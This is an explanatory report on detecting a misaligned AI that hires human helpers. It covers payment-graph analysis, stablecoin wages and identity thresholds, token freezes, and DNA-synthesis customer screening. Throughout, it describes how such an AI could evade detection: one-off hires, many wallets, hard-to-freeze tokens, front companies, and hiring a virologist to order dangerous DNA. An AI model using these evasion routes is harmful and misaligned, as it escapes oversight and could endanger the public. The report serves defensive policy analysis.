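An investigator who could see everyone's records would start by drawing a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each account is a node, and each payment is an edge with an amount and a time. Suppose five accounts pay $200 each to 40 people in different cities. Any one payment could be a friend repaying a loan, but on the graph the payments clearly fan out from the same five accounts.

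The investigator then adds other kinds of edge. Two accounts get a link if someone has used both from the same phone, if they have received nearly identical messages, or if they repeatedly act within the same few minutes. Rare coincidences deserve more weight. If *p* is the chance that two unrelated accounts would share a link, a simple score for a set of independent links is

score = Σ log₁₀(1/*p*)

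If one pair of accounts in 10,000 would share a phone by chance, a shared phone adds 4 to the pair's score. A shared message that one pair in 100 would have by chance adds 2. The total of 6 means that about one pair in a million would have both links by chance. A program looks for clusters of accounts with unusually high scores, and people investigate the highest-scoring clusters.

Software can also learn the weights from past cases. A graph neural network describes each account partly by the accounts it deals with, and repeats this several times, so information from a few payments away affects the result. The best-documented tests of this approach use payments and their timing, but not links between devices or messages.

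### Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, tests financial technology through its Innovation Hub. The Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) measured how much more money laundering banks could detect by combining their data. Real payment records are confidential, and most of the laundering in them is unknown, so the team created synthetic data. The team mapped relationships such as employment and shopping, simulated payments day by day, and compared the results with real statistics. The data covered 155,250 people and businesses, 29 financial institutions and six countries over two months.

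The team then added laundering schemes. In the more complex ones, money spread from one account through layers of others at different banks, then came back together in a final account. The money mules at each layer kept a little as pay. An AI's payroll would look somewhat different, because the helpers can keep their wages instead of passing them on to a final account.

Fixed rules applied to a single institution's data found at most 25 per cent of the launderers. Machine learning on the same data found more than twice as many. A graph neural network with data from all six countries found about 80 per cent. Most of the trained models also gave fewer false alarms than the fixed rules, about 40 per cent fewer with one institution's data and about 75 per cent fewer with a whole country's.

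The project's best-known results, three times as many launderers found and up to 80 per cent fewer false alarms, come from comparing machine learning on shared data with fixed rules on separate data. Much of that gain came from replacing the rules with machine learning, which a bank can do without sharing data. The team also picked complex schemes because they suited the purpose of the test, and assumed that records were complete and that criminals didn't change their methods.

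The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* page describes a second phase, which began in 2025 and is meant to include real-world trials. In November 2026 the page showed no results from this phase.

### Project Hertha

*Project Hertha*, a June 2025 report by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, offers a fairer comparison. It used the same type of model for each view of the data, so differences in the results came from what each party could see. The synthetic data covered 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions over a year, with 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. The project trained the models on seven of the types and used the other three to test whether they could recognise new ones.

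Banks could see everything about their own customers. The payment system's operator could see payments between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and pseudonyms for the payer and payee. Each party flagged the 1 per cent of accounts it considered riskiest.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
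| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The network view alone was slightly worse than the banks' own. Combining the two found about 12 per cent more illicit accounts than the banks found alone, which the BIS Innovation Hub calls a "material, but small improvement". The combination worked best on schemes with many accounts at several banks, and for some of these it doubled accuracy. An AI with hundreds of helpers might resemble such a scheme, but one with five would not. The payment system was much less effective against schemes with few accounts and a mixture of payment methods.

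Detection software also needs training examples. In Hertha, a model that only looked for unusual payments found 6 per cent of illicit accounts, and more than nine in ten of its alerts were wrong. A model trained on confirmed cases found 39 per cent. No network of helpers working for a misaligned AI has been confirmed, so software cannot be trained on one. But the trained model found 31 per cent of the accounts in types of scheme that were not in its training data, so training on money mules or laptop farms might help.

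### A thousand helpers among 100 million accounts

Hertha's accuracy figures apply to data in which one account in a hundred is illicit. An AI's helpers would probably be much rarer. Suppose there are 1,000 of them among 100 million accounts, and a detector flags 90 per cent of helpers and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It finds 900 helpers and raises about 100,000 false alarms. The share of alerts that are right is

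900 ÷ (900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%

Investigators would have to examine about 112 accounts for each helper they found. At an hour each, 50 people would need a year to examine all the accounts.

On data like Hertha's, with 10,000 illicit accounts in a million, the same detector would find 9,000 of them and raise 990 false alarms, so about 90 per cent of its alerts would be right. It does much worse in the first example only because helpers are a thousand times rarer there.

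Requiring several links before raising an alert can solve much of this problem. Suppose that each kind of link, such as a suspicious payer or a shared phone, appears for 90 per cent of helpers and 0.1 per cent of other people, and that the links are independent.

| Links required | Helpers found | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 810 | 100 | 89% |
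| 3 | 729 | 0.1 | Over 99.9% |

Innocent links are rarely independent, though. A married couple may share a laptop and a bank account, and colleagues work the same hours and send the same standard emails. If 5 per cent of the people with one innocent link also had the second, requiring both would leave 5,000 false alarms, and only 14 per cent of alerts would be right. That share is still about 15 times higher than with one link alone. Investigators would do best to combine links that have different innocent explanations.

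Assuming 90 per cent is also optimistic, because someone who runs a single errand may leave only one payment and a few messages. If each link appeared for half of the helpers, requiring three links would find only 125 of the 1,000. But that is plenty to begin an investigation, which could lead to other helpers.

A confirmed case makes the search much easier. The BIS Innovation Hub suggests tracing payments outwards from accounts that investigators know were involved in crime, a method that Hertha did not test. The Chapman investigation grew in roughly this way from one employer's complaint. Suppose that one in ten of the accounts connected to a known helper belongs to another helper. Among those accounts, even the detector that needs only one link would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

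An AI with only ten helpers is much harder to find without such a lead. Requiring two links would identify about eight of the ten helpers on average, but also produce 100 false alarms. Requiring three would remove the false alarms, but ten people who each did one errand may not have three links between them.

### Coordinated accounts and real friends

Social media companies can look for coordination in much the same way. They can link accounts that repeatedly post the same text within seconds of each other, share a device, or promote the same obscure websites, and then examine the clusters. Innocent coincidences can mislead them too. Football fans all post when their team scores, and the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o used the same hashtag though no one employed them. Similar wording has also become weaker evidence, since two strangers who use the same chatbot may post nearly identical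 paragraphs.

Another family of defences uses friendships instead of behaviour. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposes a way to limit Sybil attacks without a central authority that checks identities. It relies on the fact that one person can invent a million identities but can't easily get many real people to trust them. On a graph of friendships, the fake identities can therefore have any number of links to each other but only a few links, called "attack edges", to honest people.

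SybilGuard traces a long route from each member through friends of friends. Each member has a fixed table that determines where a route goes next, depending on which friend it came from. One member accepts another if enough of their routes cross. Routes between honest members nearly always cross, because a typical social network is well connected. Routes from fake identities must pass through the attack edges, and those that use the same edge merge and stay merged. Members along the route register only a limited number of identities, so with *g* attack edges and routes of *w* steps,

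accepted fakes ≤ *g* × *w*

In a simulated network of a million people, SybilGuard could accept about 2,000 fakes per attack edge, meaning a friendship between a fake and an honest person. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced this to about 10. An attacker would then need nearly 100,000 such friendships, rather than 500, before the fakes outnumbered the honest people.

Neither method would do much about real helpers, because their friendships are real. If an AI hired 1,000 people in that network, each with 30 honest friends, it would have 30,000 attack edges. SybilLimit's bound would then allow about 300,000 fakes, far more than the 1,000 accounts the AI needs. SybilGuard gives no bound above about 15,000 attack edges. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that their method is weaker against compromised honest users, since they "already have friends", and that an attacker could bribe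 or threaten people.

*The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013), a survey, describes experiments showing that several of these defences rank members by how well connected they are to a trusted member. A popular helper would therefore look more trustworthy than an honest newcomer with two friends. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) notes that SybilGuard and SybilLimit are highly vulnerable when an attacker controls well-connected members. These methods may still be useful against accounts that an AI has invented, although fake accounts on some social networks have befriended many real users.

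### When the employer is an AI

An AI might leave fewer links than the North Korean schemes did. It could write to each helper differently, have several people make the payments, and hire each helper for only one task. Each tactic would make one of the links in the table above less likely to appear.

They would also create new risks for the AI. The people who make the payments are helpers too, and any of them may talk or keep the money. Their money has to come from somewhere, so there may still be a common source one step further back. An AI that never hires anyone twice also has to keep trusting people it hasn't tested.

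Marketplaces complicate the search for a common payer. If a site like RentAHuman collects the money and pays the workers, their banks see only payments from the site, as if it were an ordinary employer. The marketplace can see who posted each task and often what they told the workers. It could immediately recognise a requester that uses one account, and might connect several accounts through posting patterns. If it chooses to look, the marketplace is therefore better placed than any bank to find an AI that hires through it.

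A high score shows only that some accounts probably have something in common. A small delivery firm, a university that pays volunteers for experiments, or a family with a shared business could produce the same pattern. Investigators would still have to find out who is responsible for the payments. A legitimate employer can usually answer that easily, whereas a shell company with no staff or a payer who can't explain where the money came from deserves more attention. Such a system could also help uncover fraudsters and foreign intelligence services, which are a better reason to build it now than a misaligned AI that may not exist.

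### Sharing data without revealing it

Payment records can reveal a person's illness, religion or political donations. A government could use a graph of a whole country's payments to find its opponents as easily as to find launderers, and a new government could change the rules against this. False alarms also harm people, since banks sometimes close the accounts of customers they consider risky.

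Cryptography offers ways to search data without exposing all of it. Aurora first tried homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Encrypting everything made the data too large to process, so the team used this method only for sensitive details such as account identifiers. It protected the payment details by adding random noise, a method called local differential privacy. With both protections, a central system covering all six countries still found about 75 per cent of launderers, compared with about 80 per cent for the best model on unprotected data.

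In federated learning, each bank keeps its records and shares only what its model has learned from them. Aurora's fully decentralised version found about twice as many launderers as separate banks using fixed rules, with 40 per cent fewer false alarms. This version protects privacy most, but each bank analysed only its own payments, so the system could miss the connections between banks that would reveal a common employer.

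None of these methods makes data completely anonymous. The BIS Innovation Hub warns that someone with the right key could decrypt the identifiers, that outside information could help identify people despite the noise, and that an attacker might reconstruct records from a shared model's updates. The Hub's *Open call*, which invited case studies for Aurora's second phase, also gives priority to secure multi-party computation, which lets several banks calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. For example, two banks could learn which suspicious accounts appear on both their lists without revealing anything about their other customers.

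Banks have begun to test such tools. Swift, the network that carries messages about international payments, ran trials with 13 banks using more than 10 million test transactions, according to the AMLP Forum. In one trial, the participants could check intelligence about suspicious accounts in real time.

Banks may be legally free to share more information than they think. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, 2026) reports that financial institutions often hold intelligence they believe they can't share, even where the law allows it. *How Multi-Party Computation Unlocks Trusted and Compliant Collaborations* (Bouman, 2025) notes that new EU anti-money-laundering rules, which take effect in July 2027, include an article on exchanging information.

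Encryption can keep a bank's staff from reading a stranger's payments, but people may still object to a system that searches everyone's payments and flags some of them. Tracing outwards from a confirmed case is easier to justify, because it involves far fewer people and its alerts are more likely to be right. But it depends on finding a first case, perhaps through a suspicious employer or a helper who talks.

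## Stablecoin wages and identity checks at exchanges

An AI without a bank account could pay its helpers in stablecoins, fixed-value tokens such as the USDC that RentAHuman accepts. North Korean remote workers already ask for their wages in stablecoins. US prosecutors allege that these workers like stablecoins because the tokens hold their value and are easy to trade for ordinary money. The allegation appears in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule from FinCEN and OFAC, the US Treasury offices that deal with money laundering and sanctions.

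A helper paid in stablecoins will usually want dollars or euros in a bank account to cover expenses such as rent. To get them, the helper needs an off-ramp, which is a service, usually an exchange, that converts digital tokens into ordinary money. Most large exchanges have to identify their customers, which makes the off-ramp a natural chokepoint for criminals who need to hide, but an AI's helper may have nothing to hide.

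### One payment of $25

Suppose an agent hires someone through a marketplace such as RentAHuman to photograph a shopfront, and pays $25 in USDC, which the company Circle issues.

Stablecoin issuers mostly sell new tokens to exchanges and other large firms, which pay in dollars. Issuers identify the firms that buy from them directly, but not the people who hold the tokens later, according to the *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

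The agent keeps its tokens in a wallet, which is essentially a secret key and a matching public address. Whoever has the key can spend the tokens at that address. In a self-hosted (or "unhosted") wallet, only the user has the key. Software can create one almost instantly, with no company involved to ask for a name. If a person bought the tokens for the agent at an exchange, the exchange will have checked that person's identity, but there may have been no check if the agent earned the tokens online or stole them.

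The marketplace then holds the $25 in escrow. It may not know who is paying, since an agent can register without a human operator. FATF's standards cover businesses that transfer or safeguard tokens for other people, which could include a marketplace that holds tokens in escrow. If regulators took this view, the marketplace would have to identify the requester. This would be the only identity check on the payer's side of the transaction, and a human proxy could still pass it.

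Finally, the worker sends the tokens to an exchange, sells them and withdraws $25 to a bank. The exchange and the bank have both correctly identified the worker, but neither has any record of the agent except possibly a wallet address.

### Payments between programs

For some purchases, an agent doesn't need a marketplace or a worker. x402, named after the HTTP status code 402 ("Payment Required"), is a protocol that lets a website charge a program for a single request. When the agent requests a page or service, the site replies with a price and a wallet address, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment. The site delivers after it, or an intermediary called a facilitator, confirms the payment. The agent needs a private key and some crypto tokens, but no account or card.

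*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that combines x402 with a registry of agents, which lets agents find one another, negotiate prices and pay. It also describes controls an owner can place on an agent's wallet, such as a spending limit or a key that expires. These controls protect the owner from the agent's mistakes, but an escaped AI could open a new wallet without them.

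Immediate payment suits purchases such as data or computing time, but human workers take longer and may do the job badly or not at all. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes a way to handle refunds and delayed delivery when agents pay in stablecoins. If arrangements like this became common, agents would have less need for a marketplace to hold the money, and transactions would no longer involve one of the few businesses able to check the payer.

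### The rules in late 2026

FATF's travel rule, the main international standard, requires details of the sender and recipient to accompany a payment. When one exchange sends tokens to another, both must hold both customers' names. Countries may set a threshold of $1,000 or €1,000, below which exchanges still collect names but normally don't have to verify them.

When an exchange customer transfers tokens to or from a self-hosted wallet, there is no second exchange to supply the name of the wallet's owner. FATF still tells the customer's exchange to collect the details, which in practice means asking the customer. If tokens go directly from one self-hosted wallet to another, no one has to collect these details, because FATF places the duty on intermediaries, not individuals.

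The EU's Transfer of Funds Regulation, which has covered cryptocurrency since the end of 2024, is stricter. It has no minimum, so exchanges must include names with even a €5 transfer between them. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-hosted wallet, the exchange must also assess whether the wallet belongs to that customer. A worker who received €1,200 from an employer's wallet would have to tell the exchange that the wallet was someone else's, which would give the exchange a reason to ask whose. This regulation doesn't cover direct transfers between two people's own wallets either.

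The United States has recently dropped several plans for stricter rules. Its travel rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more, and in November 2026 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve abandoned proposals to lower that threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026). A month earlier, FinCEN (2026) had withdrawn a proposal to make banks and exchanges verify and report certain transactions with self-hosted wallets. It cited the administration's "deregulatory agenda" and a wish to make the rules fit for purpose.

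The GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law of July 2025, takes effect on 18 January 2027. It treats approved issuers as financial institutions and requires them to be able to block and freeze tokens. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, finished its rules under the act in October, on matters such as reserves and redemption. It left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

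FinCEN and OFAC's proposal of April 2026 would make stablecoin issuers monitor their direct customers and report suspicious transactions with them, but not monitor or report transfers between other people. A companion proposal in June would likewise limit identity checks to direct customers. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that the agencies decided against requiring issuers to check every holder because they considered it unfeasible.

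### A thousand helpers

An AI that pays 1,000 helpers $25 each spends $25,000. The table shows how many $25 payments one helper would have to receive together to reach each threshold. The figures for suspicious-activity reports come from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

| Rule | Threshold | Payments of $25 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: names sent between exchanges | None | 1 |
| FATF: verified names | $1,000 | 40 |
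| EU: ownership of a self-hosted wallet | Over €1,000 | More than 40 |
| US: suspicious-activity reports by issuers now | $2,000 | 80 |
| US: travel rule | $3,000 | 120 |
| US: suspicious-activity reports by issuers, as proposed | $5,000 | 200 |

A helper who did one errand a week would take more than two years to earn $3,000, and no single payment would come near that threshold. The withdrawn American plan for a $250 threshold wouldn't have covered these payments either.

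Lower thresholds would not help much. The EU rule on transfers between exchanges is the only one in the table that covers a $25 payment, but an AI that pays from a self-hosted wallet isn't using an exchange. The worker's exchange would therefore have to rely on the worker for the payer's name, and a deceived worker could only repeat the cover story.

To an exchange, each helper looks like an honest customer with a small income, and a $25 payment for a photograph gives the exchange little reason to ask who paid.

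An exchange can learn more by comparing customers. If 200 of the 1,000 helpers used the same exchange, it would see 200 people receiving the same amount from the same address. Stablecoins usually move on public blockchains, so anyone else could see all 1,000 payments, but not the names. An AI could avoid this pattern by paying each helper from a different wallet, though graph analysis might still find a common source.

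### Small payments that exchanges noticed

FATF describes a similar case in India. An Indian exchange noticed a group of customers who connected from Southeast Asia and used their accounts only to receive USDT, Tether's stablecoin, sell it at once and withdraw the rupees. Several had logged in from the same device. Their phones were off or unreachable, but after repeated attempts the exchange contacted 21 of them through a messaging app. They said they worked in fields such as construction and restaurants.

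Investigators concluded that Indians in scam centres, mainly in Cambodia and Myanmar, were sending their wages home through a payment company in the region. The data showed 241 users in or near known scam compounds in Cambodia and also revealed compounds unknown to the authorities. India's financial intelligence agency then blocked the payment company. FATF calls these workers trafficked, so the discovery also mattered for their safety.

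The exchange found this because it asked why so many people were doing the same odd thing and kept trying to reach them. The customers' identities alone would not have exposed it. The workers were also easier to detect because they lived close together, shared devices and cashed out immediately. An AI's helpers might not share these traits. A thousand people in different cities who sold their tokens whenever they needed money would look much less alike.

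In a French case from early 2025, an exchange noticed a customer who made small, frequent transfers to one outside wallet for no obvious reason. Blockchain-tracing software linked the receiving wallet to addresses already sanctioned for terrorist financing, and the exchange reported the customer. Keeping the payments small did not hide them, and may have made them look more suspicious. But the software needed a list of known bad addresses, and an AI's new wallet would not be on one.

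### Freezing the payer's tokens

A stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens without knowing who holds them. Most stablecoins run on a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that controls every transfer, and the issuer can set it to block transfers from a particular address. Some issuers can also destroy the tokens and issue replacements, for example to return money to fraud victims.

Freezing an address is more useful against an AI than most identity checks are, because nobody has to establish first whether the owner is a person, a company or a program. If police question a helper and find the address that paid them, and a court orders a freeze, the AI loses whatever is still at that address. An AI that kept its whole payroll in one wallet could lose it because one helper talked to the police.

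Existing cases can involve large sums. In June 2025 the US Justice Department asked a court to forfeit more than $225.3 million in stablecoins that it linked to investment fraud. The network behind them had made hundreds of thousands of transactions, but that complexity alone didn't protect the money. In February 2026 prosecutors announced the seizure of another $61 million. The complaint about North Korean remote workers, which covers more than $7.74 million, is closer to the wages discussed here.

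These successes are small next to the problem. FATF cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that illicit transactions totalled $154 billion in 2025 and that stablecoins made up 84 per cent of them, or about $129 billion. The $225.3 million seized is less than 0.2 per cent of that. The comparison is rough, because the authorities also made other seizures and the same money can be counted several times as it moves. Still, it gives little reason to think that a typical illicit payment is frozen.

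Tracing money is also easier than stopping it. After North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025, investigators tracing the money counted more than 125,000 wallets that the launderers had used. Those wallets also show how quickly software can spread money while people prepare warrants. The operators of Garantex, a Russian-linked exchange under US sanctions, allegedly moved their stablecoins to a new wallet every day to confuse tracing companies. An AI could do this more often and without paying staff.

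The law may also give issuers no grounds to block or freeze the payments. FinCEN and OFAC describe the duty to block transactions mainly in connection with sanctions, and an undiscovered AI won't be on a sanctions list. A court can order a freeze in a criminal case, but paying someone to photograph a shopfront is not a crime. Investigators would need evidence about where the money came from or what the photographs were for.

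### Avoiding the exchange

A helper paid in stablecoins can avoid cashing out at an exchange by spending the tokens directly. FATF reports that North Korea's main arms-trading organisation has tried since at least 2023 to pay for goods with stablecoins, and that North Korean entities have used USDT in deals for military equipment and copper. Such payments never pass through an exchange. Everyday expenses are harder to pay this way. According to FinCEN and OFAC, most users hold stablecoins to store value, trade other digital assets or use smart contracts, so few landlords are likely to accept them yet. If more sellers start accepting stablecoins, identity checks at exchanges will matter less.

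A helper can also sell the tokens to another person for cash, or to a broker who doesn't check identity. FATF calls these informal routes a "critical loophole", and notes that some exchanges are in countries with few rules or none. Transfers between two customers of the same exchange often appear only in its internal records, so an unlicensed exchange may have no reliable record of either party. FATF has tried to measure how much money moves directly between people, but couldn't give a firm figure because the estimates from companies that track it differed too much.

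A launderer needs these routes to hide their own name. A deceived helper has no reason to use them, and would probably pick a well-known exchange with low fees. The informal market matters more to helpers who know the work is illegal, and to an AI that wants cash for something it can't buy with tokens.

An AI could also protect itself from freezes by choosing tokens that are harder to freeze. FATF suggests that the freezing of USDT at addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard in mid-2025 may push sanctioned Iranians towards DAI, a stablecoin whose issuer has no freeze function. Issuers can also lose control of a token when someone creates a "wrapped" copy of it on another blockchain. Helpers might accept less familiar tokens for slightly higher pay, but each extra step would make the job look stranger.

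### Whether to check self-hosted wallets

FATF considers direct payments between self-hosted wallets a key vulnerability because no business identifies the parties or reports suspicious activity. It suggests that countries consider requiring stablecoin issuers to monitor how people use the tokens after the first sale.

The strictest option is an allow-list, which lets a token move only between wallets whose owners have passed an identity check. A Swiss financial institution plans to issue this kind of stablecoin in Swiss francs. Banks or exchanges would verify the owners of self-hosted wallets, and the smart contract would reject all other wallets. An AI could not use such a token from its own wallet, but it could have a person register one and hand over the key. That one wallet could pay all 1,000 helpers.

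A daily limit on each wallet would be less intrusive, but it would do little without an allow-list. An unverified wallet limited to sending $1,000 a day could still pay 40 helpers, and an AI could open 25 such wallets to pay all 1,000 helpers on the same day.

Opponents of these checks have strong privacy arguments. A public blockchain records payments permanently, so a company that links a name to an address can see that address's past and future transactions as well as the payment it asked about. If the company's records leak, thieves and stalkers can read them too. FATF acknowledges that allow-lists may drive away people who want to stay anonymous for privacy reasons.

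Allow-lists could also restrict people's access to money. In countries with weak or unstable currencies, some people keep their savings in stablecoins. The hundreds of millions of people without official identity documents would find it hardest to get on an allow-list, and many of them can't open a bank account either. A misaligned AI with one willing human proxy could get on the list more easily than they could.

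The American regulator FinCEN also thinks that making stablecoin issuers report suspicious transfers between other people could be more of a burden than it is worth, even though it and OFAC believe that most illicit stablecoin activity takes place in transfers that don't involve the issuer.

Universal wallet checks seem a poor way to stop an AI from paying helpers, because they would burden every user and the AI would need only one more accomplice to get around them. Identifying requesters on marketplaces where software can hire people would hinder the AI about as much and affect far fewer people. It would miss an AI that recruits in private chats and pays from its own wallet. In that case, freezing the funds is the better option, provided that someone finds the address before the money moves.

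## Screening gene synthesis orders by customer and by purpose

Sellers of some dangerous products, including synthetic DNA, already ask customers what the product is for, though a $25 payment for a photograph gives nobody much reason to ask. A biologist sends a company a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and posts it. Nearly all of these orders are for useful work such as vaccines and diagnostics. But Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, point out that a malicious buyer could use synthetic DNA to create a pathogen without having a live sample of it.

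*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers regard synthesis as the key chokepoint for preventing misuse, because it turns a digital sequence into physical genetic material. A misaligned AI might know a lot of biology, but it would still need someone to order the DNA, receive it and work with it in a laboratory.

### Sequence, customer and use

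A provider can check the order itself by comparing its sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A match is called a "sequence of concern". The result doesn't depend on who the buyer is or what they say. But the provider can't decide whether to ship the order from this check alone, because vaccine developers often need sequences from dangerous pathogens.

The provider can also check the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of rules from 2024: American and British government guidance, an international standard, and a protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. Under all four, providers should verify every customer's identity. If the order contains a sequence of concern, the provider should also find out whether the customer belongs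 to a genuine life sciences institution and has done relevant research.

Finally, the provider can ask what the DNA is for. All four sets of rules call for a written description of the intended use when an order contains a sequence of concern. Providers told Carter and colleagues that customers often write just "research purposes". Longer answers can be hard to judge too. At one workshop, a participant with a PhD in biomedical engineering tried to assess several flagged sequences and came away with "new appreciation" for the people who screen orders for a living.

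IBBIS, a Geneva nonprofit that supports DNA screening, has therefore designed an order form that asks for other evidence. The best evidence is a signature from the institution's biosafety officer, who oversees biological risks there. Customers without that signature can offer past publications, grants or business plans.

### A hired researcher and a front company

Suppose an AI pays a working virologist to order DNA from a dangerous virus. The virologist passes the identity check, works at a real institution and has published on similar viruses. The screening software flags the sequence, but flagged sequences are normal in this field. The virologist can describe a false project that fits their career.

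The biosafety officer is a more serious obstacle, because this is a second person who has no part in the scheme and may know what the laboratory is working on. However, Carter and colleagues found that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process, so a provider can't simply refuse every customer who lacks a signature.

A virologist who has been deceived would answer honestly, and might believe that they are ordering for a small diagnostics company. The provider then learns more by asking who will end up with the DNA. Under the American, British and industry rules, providers should ask whether the customer is the end user, and should make resellers confirm that they have checked their own customers. An AI would then need somebody to pose as the diagnostics company. But these checks rely on customers to disclose that they are buying for someone else, and Carter and colleagues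 consider them the least developed part of customer screening.

A front company can be properly registered and have a real director with a real passport. It would have more trouble showing a research record or any outside oversight, though an honest start-up can have trouble with this too. Screeners may also mistake a false company for a real one. In a small test by Acelas and colleagues, ten AI screening set-ups examined an invented customer whose supposed employer resembled a real Belgian biotechnology company. All ten caught most of the warning signs, but eight accepted the employer because they found information about the real company.

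Even so, these checks greatly reduce the number of people who could help. Almost any of the hundreds of thousands of people on RentAHuman could collect a parcel, but very few are likely to have published research on dangerous viruses. Those who have would also understand what they were ordering, so they would be harder to deceive than a courier and more likely to become alarmed.

### The 1918 influenza test

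The best-known test of these checks involved the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. In late 2023, two graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered DNA fragments of the virus from 38 companies under FBI supervision, according to Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026). Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who led the team, told a US Senate committee that 36 of the companies shipped DNA, and that together they sent enough to make the virus three times over (Esvelt, 2024).

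The customer should have looked suspicious, having used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research and falsely claimed to work for an organisation. Quillette adds that this organisation did no laboratory experiments and the delivery address had no laboratory. Only one company noticed a possible hazard and asked for proof relating to biosafety.

The result reflects badly on sequence screening and customer checks. The students had disguised the orders only "lightly", according to the researchers' account quoted by UNMC, so most companies' sequence screening missed orders it should have caught. Their customer checks also failed to flag an organisation with no obvious use for any DNA. The test shows much less about checks of purpose, because a provider that doesn't flag the sequence has no reason to ask the customer to explain it.

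In defence of the companies, screening in the United States was voluntary at the time. In an earlier test, in 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a tiny piece of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a house in London. Some biosecurity professionals objected that buying DNA is only the first step in a complicated process, and that there are many other ways to get a pathogen (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Sceptics can raise the same objections to the later test.

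The first objection has less force against the MIT test, which obtained enough DNA for a whole virus instead of one small piece. Esvelt argues that thousands of people now have the skills for the remaining steps, though he concedes that the 1918 virus may not cause a pandemic today. A virologist hired by an AI would probably be one of them, whatever the true number. In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt concludes that biotechnology's benefits are "profoundly vulnerable to misuse".

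Screening may have improved since 2023, but it still has gaps. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* reports that in 2025 a company sent its authors a short fragment of Ebola DNA at a shared office "with zero questions." The fragment was far short of a complete virus, and a single order can't show how common such lapses are.

### Rules in late 2026

The US government has used research funding to encourage screening. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department page, explains that anyone with federal life sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA from providers that followed the framework. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone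 else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit.

The 2024 framework relied on providers to declare that they complied. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for screening services and test them. Providers must also carry out know-your-customer checks, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones must refuse any job that an approved screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

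| Rules | Status | Check on intended use |
|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2024 | Replaced in November 2026 | Written description for sequences of concern |
| US policy, 2026 | Binding on federally funded buyers, in stages until October 2027 | Know-your-customer checks, with detailed standards still to come from NIST |
| UK guidance, 2024 | Voluntary | Written description for sequences of concern |
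| EU Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Adoption expected in 2027 | Providers would have to assess each customer's legitimate need |

How far the new American policy screens orders by purpose will depend largely on how NIST writes the standards. A know-your-customer check could cover only the customer's name and employer, or it could also require evidence of what the customer plans to do. The EU proposal is clearer about this. It would apply to every company that sells synthetic DNA in the EU, and Mehta and Hopkins report that fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

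The American policy doesn't cover buyers without federal funding. A front company is unlikely to have a federal research grant, so for now much depends on whether its supplier chooses to screen all customers. Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could close this gap. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers all suppliers, whoever their customers are.

Companies that make synthetic DNA mostly support such a law, partly because firms that screen orders now compete with firms that save money by not screening. In June 2026, some of the industry's leaders signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, which GEN published as *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

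### Explosives precursors

The EU already has a binding law that makes sellers of chemicals that can be turned into explosives ask what buyers want them for. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the public from buying the most dangerous of these chemicals above set concentrations. Member states may license exceptions for some of them. Before granting a licence, officials must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a safer alternative would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether they have a criminal record.

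Businesses don't need a licence, but they must show the seller proof of identity and state their trade and how they will use the chemical. The seller then has to judge whether that use fits the trade. For example, a cleaning company and a hairdresser may both have good reasons to buy the same chemical, but in different amounts. In the standard declaration, the buyer also agrees to pass the product on only to customers who make a similar declaration.

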